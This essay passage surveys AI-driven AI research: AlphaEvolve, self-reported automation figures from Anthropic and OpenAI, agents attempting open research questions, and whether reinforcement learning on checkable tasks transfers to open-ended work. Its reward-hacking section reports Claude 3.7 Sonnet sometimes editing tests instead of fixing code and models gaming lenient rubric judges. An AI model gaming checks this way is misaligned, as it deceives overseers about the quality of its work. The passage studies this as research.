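*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. Keeping only the best program could lead to a dead end, so AlphaEvolve also preserves variety, for example by keeping good programs of different lengths. Suppose a scheduling program leaves 10% of a data centre idle. One small change reduces this to 9.5%, while a complete rewrite leaves 11% idle. Keeping only the best program would discard the rewrite, even though a later change to it might bring the figure down to 8%.

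AlphaZero's network learns from every batch of games, but AlphaEvolve's basic cycle doesn't retrain its language model. AlphaEvolve can still speed up AI development by improving the software and hardware that developers use. Novikov and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that one of the system's scheduling rules recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. The system also made a kernel, a short routine for a basic operation, 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

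The two figures for the kernel show how little speeding up one component can shorten training. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that shortened training by 1%, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time, so even an instantaneous kernel would shorten training by only about 5%.

The gains inside Google are self-reported. *CodeEvolve* (2025) is a partial outside check on the method, since its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. People still had to decide what to measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

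### What the companies report about their own research

Anthropic similarly tests how much its models can speed up the code that trains a small language model. In November 2025, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 made the code about 16 times faster. The company treats a fourfold speed-up as four to eight hours' work for a skilled person. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on such optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging.

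A fast score on one task is weak evidence about a company's research as a whole, so Anthropic and OpenAI have published broader measures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives figures for code. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. Every figure in the table is self-reported.

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
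|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Merged code per engineer | About 8 times the 2024 level | Anthropic |
| AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Speed-up from using Claude | About 4 times | Survey of Anthropic staff |
| Agents' effort per day of human work | 3.1 agent-workdays in August 2026 | OpenAI |

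Most of these figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than useful results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied. The 26% figure comes closer to measuring responsibility for research, but it depends on what Anthropic's models classify as leading.

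OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had built its "automated research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the definition, a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge whether it had met this goal. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

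Anthropic has also compared research decisions made by Claude and by people. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This is some evidence that judgement is improving too, though Anthropic was evaluating its own model, and making good individual decisions is easier than running a whole project.

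### Agents with an open research question

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. The first question was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights. The second was how to build an alarm that detects, without knowing the right answers, when a model for tables of data has become less accurate.

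For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate GPU credits. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on the alarm had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. One of the authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

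Both agents started with reasonable ideas, which the authors said resembled their own early ones. They gave up on the ambitious ideas too soon. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Each left more than half of its model budget unspent.

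Each agent could also send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human authors. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

If AI can recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it, developers could use an AI reviewer's verdicts as a training reward. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that both papers under review were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. Training on the verdicts of such a lenient reviewer would reward bad papers.

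A second run on the alarm question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had most of the same problems, although this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The study is still small. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The reviewers had also spent months on their questions, while the agents had days. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. The researchers could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic limits the model's abilities in AI research.

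The experiment is good evidence that by mid-2026 AI was much better at engineering than at research judgement. It is much weaker evidence about how fast AI can improve, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of their progress comes from open-ended research and how much from improving results on known measures.

### Can the feedback loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether AI research could keep accelerating without any more researchers or computer chips. In their basic model, it does so if

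r × e × c > 1

Here r is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, e is how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable, and c is how much more capable AI becomes as algorithms improve. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They set c at 6.5, which means that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to the ECI. The condition then becomes e > 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

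Anthropic's best models gained 16 ECI points between early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the fourfold speed-up its staff reported is accurate, it amounts to only about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. The product is then 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6, so the loop would gradually weaken without more people or chips.

But this result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With the other inputs unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough. They also think the gain per point is rising, so a self-sustaining acceleration could begin soon even if it has not begun yet.

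To reduce the uncertainty, they ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that stage became free, the total cost would fall only by half. Some components have natural limits too. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

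The loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues separate these "narrow" abilities from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and speeding up its own training, but slowly at managing a company. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

### Practice that a data centre can't provide

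Tom Reed (2026) expects the gap between narrow and broad ability to last. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, he argues that even fully automated AI research would not quickly make AI superhuman at most other work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Reed starts from the claim that AI becomes good at what it can practise. The internet contains an enormous amount of actual code, but for most jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. He compares learning those jobs from text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. An AI company could write its own tests of, say, running a restaurant, but without real customers it couldn't tell whether a higher score meant a better restaurant.

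Reed thinks simulation doesn't solve this problem. Lee objected that a simulator's builders lack the right data. Reed goes further, arguing that some of the data doesn't exist yet. Nobody, perhaps not even the customers, knows how much people will pay for a new product until they can buy it. Reed associates this point with the economist Friedrich Hayek. If Reed is right, a more intelligent simulator couldn't produce the missing information, because that information exists only once people make choices in a market.

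Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess and may have exceptions. AI companies are their own customers for programming and for some legal, marketing and communications work, so they can collect real feedback without selling anything. They could also build factories and record the workers, though this would be slow and expensive.

The market argument is strongest for new products. AI forecasting systems can predict elections, which also depend on millions of people's choices, without running practice elections. But AI did worse at conditional forecasts, which a company needs before launching a product.

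### Could AI learn on the job?

People often succeed in unfamiliar jobs without thousands of practice runs. An AI that learned as efficiently could start a job as a beginner and improve as it worked, and developers could combine what many copies learned. Cunningham and colleagues accept that a narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover such a learning method, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

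Reed replies that past gains in efficiency came mostly from better data, and that no learning method can help if there is no relevant data. He also doubts that researchers inside a data centre could tell which learning method was best without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

His reply about missing data is a weak objection to learning on the job, because an AI starts to receive data as soon as it starts work. Choosing a learning method is a more serious problem. Researchers could hold back some games, programming languages and scientific datasets, then measure how quickly each method learned them. This would automatically score the ability to learn, but the best method for learning games might not be the best for learning to manage people.

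Current models seem to have a long way to go. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and didn't improve, even though they could keep notes on what they had learned. A lack of market data can't explain this, since a board game has fixed rules and quick feedback. The result supports Reed's view that AI can't yet learn like a person, but researchers could work on this weakness entirely inside a data centre.

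AI companies aren't isolated from the economy either. A reader of Reed's essay argues that they will keep deploying AI in the industries where deployment is easiest, and that the resulting data may be enough to train much broader skills. Reed would count this as progress through deployment. So they disagree mainly about how much real experience AI needs and how soon it can get it.

To help settle this, a company could spend a year on largely automated AI research without collecting any new data about shops, and then have its models from before and after that year each run several hundred real shops for six months, with the same budget and the same kinds of customers. If Reed is right, the newer model would earn little more than the older one and learn little faster, even if its benchmark scores had risen a lot. If better learning methods can replace most of the missing practice, the newer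 model might start no better but would improve much faster. Higher profits from the first week would be even stronger evidence against Reed. The company would have to keep shop data out of training that year, because otherwise either view could explain the newer model's success.

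## Do skills trained on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that cannot be checked?

Reed expects AI to become good mainly at what it can practise. Reasoning models are a good test of this view, because developers train them heavily on mathematics and programming but people use them for many other kinds of work. If practice on checkable problems also made a model better at giving advice or managing a project, it would matter much less which tasks a computer can check.

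### How a model learns from its own answers

RLVR starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text. In a common version, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, each with its own chain of reasoning. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
2. A verifier gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
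3. The training program calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the model writes four answers, one of them right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

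| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 384 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training makes the reasoning that led to 408 more likely and the other three chains less likely. Once the model gets three of four answers right, each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73, so the less common result always has the larger effect.

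If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens in about 66% of groups when each answer has a 10% chance of being correct. One remedy is partial credit. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) gives a reward of 0.25 to a program that meets 3 of 12 requirements, but no reward if the program breaks a feature that worked before.

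Unlike AlphaZero, GRPO does not use search to improve on the model's own choices, so the model can learn only from the best of its own attempts.

The verifier checks only the final answer, so a flawed attempt that happens to reach the right answer gets as much credit as a sound one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that training should still favour sound reasoning on average, as long as sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. For example, suppose that 30% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest use flawed reasoning, which gives it 20% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.41. Sound attempts average 0.49 more than this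 and flawed ones 0.21 less.

### Toner's two questions

Toner argues in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that the pace of AI progress depends largely on which areas beyond mathematics and programming allow a computer to grade answers to hard problems, and on how much training in areas with such grading improves a model's work in others.

She points out that a question can have a definite answer and still be hard to grade. A proposed chemical reaction either produces a certain substance or doesn't, but someone has to run the experiment to find out. A request for a poem has no single right answer, yet a program can easily check whether the poem has 14 lines and avoids the letter "e". Developers are trying substitutes for a verifier, such as rubrics (written marking criteria) that another AI model applies.

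There are good reasons to expect some transfer. Toner notes that reasoning models seem to have learned to notice mistakes, try again, and break problems into smaller parts. These habits should be useful in almost any subject. She guessed that automatic grading would spread to only a small share of the tasks people care about, but that training on those tasks would generalise well. Developers would then need only hundreds or thousands of hand-made examples to get excellent results in each new area.

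### Practice compared with imitation

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) first compares more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Those trained with RL generally kept or improved their abilities outside mathematics, while many of those trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example answers, got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. The models also differed in many other ways, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment.

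They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by GRPO, with a reward for correct answers, and another by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. The table shows average scores on four tests of each kind.

| Tests | Before training | After RL | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
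| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper gives 60.0 as the RL average in the second row, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Supervised fine-tuning improved the model's mathematics almost as much as RL did, but made it much worse at simpler tasks, such as answering questions about a conversation. A third copy of the model, trained to imitate shorter solutions, scored 29.0 on the simpler tasks.

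The difference probably arises because RL trains a model on its own answers and so changes it less. Huan and colleagues asked the trained models to write a resignation email. They found 14 words in the RL model's reply that the original model would have ranked differently, and 158 in the fine-tuned model's reply, including many that belong in a mathematical solution, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

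The experiment is good evidence that RL does less damage than imitation. It is weaker evidence of transfer to tasks that can't be checked, because all 12 tests have answers that a computer can score.

### From mathematics to conversation

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that kind of transfer. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts at a time and varied both the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. They used PPO, which compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group's average.

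The last column of the table gives the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended requests. A language model judges each reply against one from a reference model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for reply length.

| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
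| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Questions in many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Questions in many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier raised a model's chat score from 4.3 to 29.9, although the training included no chat requests. So skills can transfer from checkable problems to open-ended ones. But training with both a reward model and chat requests raised the score by twice as much. A model that other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions scored only 30.3, so more checkable data didn't close the gap.

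Training the model on chat improved its mathematics almost as much as training it on mathematics did, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. This is likely because the original model already knew much of the mathematics, and many kinds of RL would have made it use this knowledge more reliably. Training on mathematics was still slightly better for the hardest competition problems.

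The size of the chat gains depends on the judge. With a different judge, the scores fell to 8.9 for mathematics with a verifier and 21.9 for chat with a reward model. The order stayed the same, but Yin and colleagues didn't use the second judge on the untrained model, so the rise from 4.3 to 29.9 was measured with only one judge. Neither judge's scores measure whether someone who followed the model's advice would be better off.

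The study also provides a small test of Toner's guess. If practice on checkable problems made other skills easier to learn, a model trained first on mathematics and then on chat should do better at chat than one trained only on chat. The model trained on both scored 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2, while the chat-only model scored 61.2. The two scored about the same on a second chat test. The model trained on both had the best mathematics score, 83.2. At this scale, training on mathematics first did not clearly help the model learn chat, though the result might be different for a much larger model.

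### The same practice can have opposite effects

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models from different families, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems. The table shows some of their results. AIME is an American mathematics contest for school students.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
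|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Questions about a conversation | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse, although a few of these changes were tiny. Both models did worse on two safety tests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model family, because Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen had not.

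Cheng and colleagues' results also cast doubt on some of the transfer that Huan and colleagues reported. Both teams gave the same planning test to the same original Qwen model, which scored 10.7 in Huan and colleagues' study and 54.3 in Cheng and colleagues' study. The RL-trained versions scored 65.4 and 66.1, respectively. Most of the 55-point gain in Huan and colleagues' study therefore seems to come from how they tested the original model. Instruction following improved slightly in their study but fell by nearly seven points in Cheng and colleagues' study.

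To explain such mixed results, Cheng and colleagues suggest that RL mainly changes which methods a model prefers, and that these preferences carry over to tasks that look similar to it. In a simplified version of their theory, with one training problem,

new preference ∝ old preference × (change during training)ᶜ

where c measures how similar the new task looks to the training problem. Suppose a model chooses algebra half the time and trying every case the other half. Training on a problem that suits algebra raises algebra's share there to 90%, a factor of 1.8, and lowers the other method's share to 10%, a factor of 0.2. With c = 0.5, algebra's share on a new task rises to 75%. That helps if the task needs algebra. If only trying every case would work, the model's chance of choosing the right method falls from 50% to 25%.

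Some subjects also seem to help others more than others help them. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports on specialist models for mathematics, code, general reasoning and database queries. For each model, it calculates a minimum accuracy in the other three subjects that holds with high confidence. Nine of the 12 combinations improved on the original model. Training in mathematics helped the other subjects most, but training in those subjects did little for mathematics.

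### Does RL add new abilities?

If RL only brings out what a model has already learned from human text, practice on checkable tasks may not take it far beyond people in other areas. Researchers usually study whether RL does more than this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

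Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After RL, it solves one in 60% of attempts and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, its average success rate rises from 5% to 30%. With 100 attempts per problem, its average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from over 99% to 50%. RL has made the model more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

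In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights led its RL-trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. They conclude that RL made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Training on answers from a stronger model, by contrast, did teach new ways of reasoning.

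Wen and colleagues object that a model with many attempts can be right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. When they also required another AI model to judge the reasoning correct, the RL-trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But luck can't explain all of the original model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues checked its reasoning by hand for some of the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems in one set. Programs are also unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

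The result seems to depend on the task. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, mathematics training lowered Qwen's score with 1,024 attempts per problem from 90% to 83% on AIME 2024, a difference of two problems. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, the score rose from 34% to 51%. The researchers also classified Qwen's methods on 240 questions. After RL, it used fewer methods per question, but about 13% of its answers used a method that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. These methods may have been rare rather than new, since a method with a 5% chance of appearing in each attempt would be absent from all 16 attempts 44% of the time.

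*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL makes a model more reliable at steps it can already do, which lets it complete long solutions that were practically impossible for it before. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If practice raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will succeed about once in eight attempts. A model that practised only on the full problem would rarely get a reward, so *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum that can give it a training signal on problems it has never solved.

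In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how few word choices RL needs to change. They compared a small Qwen model with its RL-trained version on 120 AIME problems. RL had raised the success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the original model write the answers, but replaced its word with the RL model's wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This raised the original model's success rate to 18.4%. Making the original model begin with "Alright", with no other changes, raised its success rate to 13.2%.

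These results support the view that the original model could already do most of what the tasks required. But they don't show that the RL model's contribution was trivial. A chess player who gets a grandmaster's advice on two moves may owe the win to those moves. Each word taken from the RL model also influenced everything after it, and the answers became nearly twice as long.

For someone using a model, reliability may matter more than the range of solutions. A hundred answers are much less useful when nobody can tell which is best, as with advice about a job offer, than when a proof assistant can pick out a correct proof. The dispute over whether RLVR gives models new solutions matters more for superhuman ability. AlphaZero found strategies that no professional had known, but the evidence that RLVR can do the same in language models is still mixed.

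### Larger models and longer work

The transfer experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones. Small models may lack knowledge that larger ones could apply to new subjects. In Yin and colleagues' study, each answer was a single reply of at most 3,072 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas a professional may work on one project for weeks.

Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, which supplies training data, tested a much larger model on much longer tasks. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts, and it improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. In one of these, SWE-Marathon, the model must build complete software systems that could take an expert up to 400 hours, and no training task was that long. The model solved one of the 20 tasks before the training and five after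 it. That is too few to prove much alone, but the combined improvement across the benchmarks was too large to be due to chance.

The original model had usually come close to solving the tasks it failed, and on one benchmark its typical failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. On the tasks that it could solve only after training, the model followed the whole specification, wrote its own tests from the requirements and checked that older features still worked. These habits would help in many kinds of office work. The same group had earlier found some transfer in the other direction, when training a model on office tasks raised its score on SWE-bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. But all six benchmarks in the new study consist of checkable computing tasks, so they don't show whether the model would also write a better business plan.

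In tests on more realistic work, METR and Kirgis et al. both found that the leading companies' models were weaker at judgement than at technical work such as coding. This gap could arise because practice transfers only partly to work that can't be checked, or because judgement is harder to learn.

When a leading model succeeds at open-ended work, outsiders usually can't tell why. Toner gives the example of Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said it had trained the system with RL on browsing tasks. The company may have found a way to grade such tasks automatically on a large scale, or earlier training on mathematics and code may have meant that the model needed only a little practice at browsing. Only the second explanation involves transfer. A company could test it by measuring the same model on professional work before and after a stage of training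 that used only verifiable rewards.

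## Can open-ended work be made checkable?

Developers don't have to rely on transfer if they can score open-ended work directly. OpenAI may have done this for Deep Research. Patel and Kourabi (2025) say in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI trained the system partly on tasks with known answers and partly on tasks that another language model graded against written criteria. They are industry analysts, so their account is second-hand, but if it is right, transfer explains only part of the product's success.

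A model judge is a language model that grades another model's work. Unlike a reward model, such as the one Yin and colleagues used to improve chat, it can follow written instructions without first learning from people's preferences. Developers can ask a judge for an overall mark or give it a rubric, which lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain.

### How a rubric scores a medical answer

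Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a training reward:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. If the only criterion is that the final answer is correct, the formula gives an ordinary verifiable reward.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of chemical quantity), but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity rapidly can cause harm.

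The table applies a shortened version of their rubric to two invented answers. The long answer works through the formula, calls the condition severe and recommends all 780 mEq without a warning. The short answer recommends 150 mEq over four hours and explains why, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Long answer, lenient judge | Long answer, strict judge | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
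| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Explains why treatment starts with a partial dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then lowers the dose for safety | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Says the condition is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
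| Doesn't recommend the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Reward | – | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The lenient judge gives the long answer full credit for two criteria that it only half meets. As a result, this dangerous answer earns a slightly higher reward than the safe one, so training would make such answers more likely. The strict judge correctly scores the safe answer higher.

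### Do rubrics work better than a simple mark?

In the best controlled comparison, from the same paper, Gunjal and colleagues trained copies of a small Qwen model on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives an overall mark | 23.9% |
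| Judge gives an overall mark after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge uses a rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model trained with a rubric based on a reference answer scored 12 points higher on HealthBench than one trained with an overall mark alone, but only about four points higher than one trained with a judge that could see the reference answer. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the knowledge in the reference answer, which somebody has to supply. HealthBench also favours rubric training because it scores answers with rubrics. On multiple-choice science questions, where listing more points can't help, the best rubric method beat the overall mark by only about 7% in relative terms.

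### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Patel and Kourabi describe a robot arm being trained to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm learned to turn the block upside down. They also report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited a program's tests instead of fixing the program.

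*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how the problem develops during training. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on medical questions twice, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. A panel of three leading models not used in the training then checked the judges' decisions. Whenever the Qwen model began to earn credit for a new criterion, the researchers recorded whether all three panel members thought the criterion was unmet.

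| Measure, medical questions | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% | 92% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected | 39% early on, 65% at the end | 15–21% throughout |
| HealthBench score | Peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450 | Still rising at the end |
| Change in overall quality, judged without a rubric on a 7-point scale | −2.26 | −0.95 |

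With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. By the end, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress was false. The judge's most common mistake, as in the bicarbonate example, was giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion.

A better judge greatly reduced these mistakes, but the last row shows that the answers still got worse overall. When using the rubric, the panel preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 86% of prompts, but without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

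Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics are partly to blame. About 90% of the rubrics' total weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised errors or other faults. An expert can list the facts an answer needs but not every false statement it might contain. A model can therefore raise its score by adding material, even if some of it is wrong.

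This makes the HealthBench gains in the earlier comparison harder to interpret, since a model's HealthBench score can rise while its answers get worse in other ways. But the panel's language models may share biases about length or style, and the researchers trained only one model for each setting. Doctors would need to compare the answers to tell which of the panel's verdicts are right.

Developers can respond by using stronger judges, penalizing false statements and stopping training earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that shows when to stop without an expensive panel. It compares the probability the model assigns to an answer with and without the rubric in its instructions. In every run, this signal peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

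### Who builds practice environments?

Some office work is easier to check by its results than by reading an answer. For such work, companies build practice environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and an automatic grader. Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people in the industry, describe a copy of Airbnb in which a model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. Other environments imitate a spreadsheet program or a financial terminal.

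More than 35 companies had started selling such environments by January 2026, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). Older data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor sell them too, and AI companies build some themselves. Software engineers make the simulated programs, while doctors, lawyers and finance professionals write many of the tasks, solutions and rubrics.

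A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product like the messaging program Slack can cost about $300,000. Each task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that training on a task costs another $2,400 in computing. It assumes that developers use each task five times, with 64 attempts per use and 500,000 tokens per attempt. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, each use costs $480. At those prices, a copy of Slack with 300 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $600,000 to build and $720,000 to train on. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in arguing that buyers should pay for good ones.

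Total spending is uncertain. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. The venture capital firm Wing, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, estimates that Anthropic was spending only tens of millions a year on coding and computer-use environments.

Money doesn't guarantee good tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality, and said graders usually need many revisions. Flawed tests made SWE-bench scores hard to trust, and in training they would also reinforce bad behavior in the model. Tasks must be neither too easy nor impossible, and several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time. The main bottleneck is the hard but ordinary work of managing enough experts while keeping quality high.

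### Physics problems from a simulator

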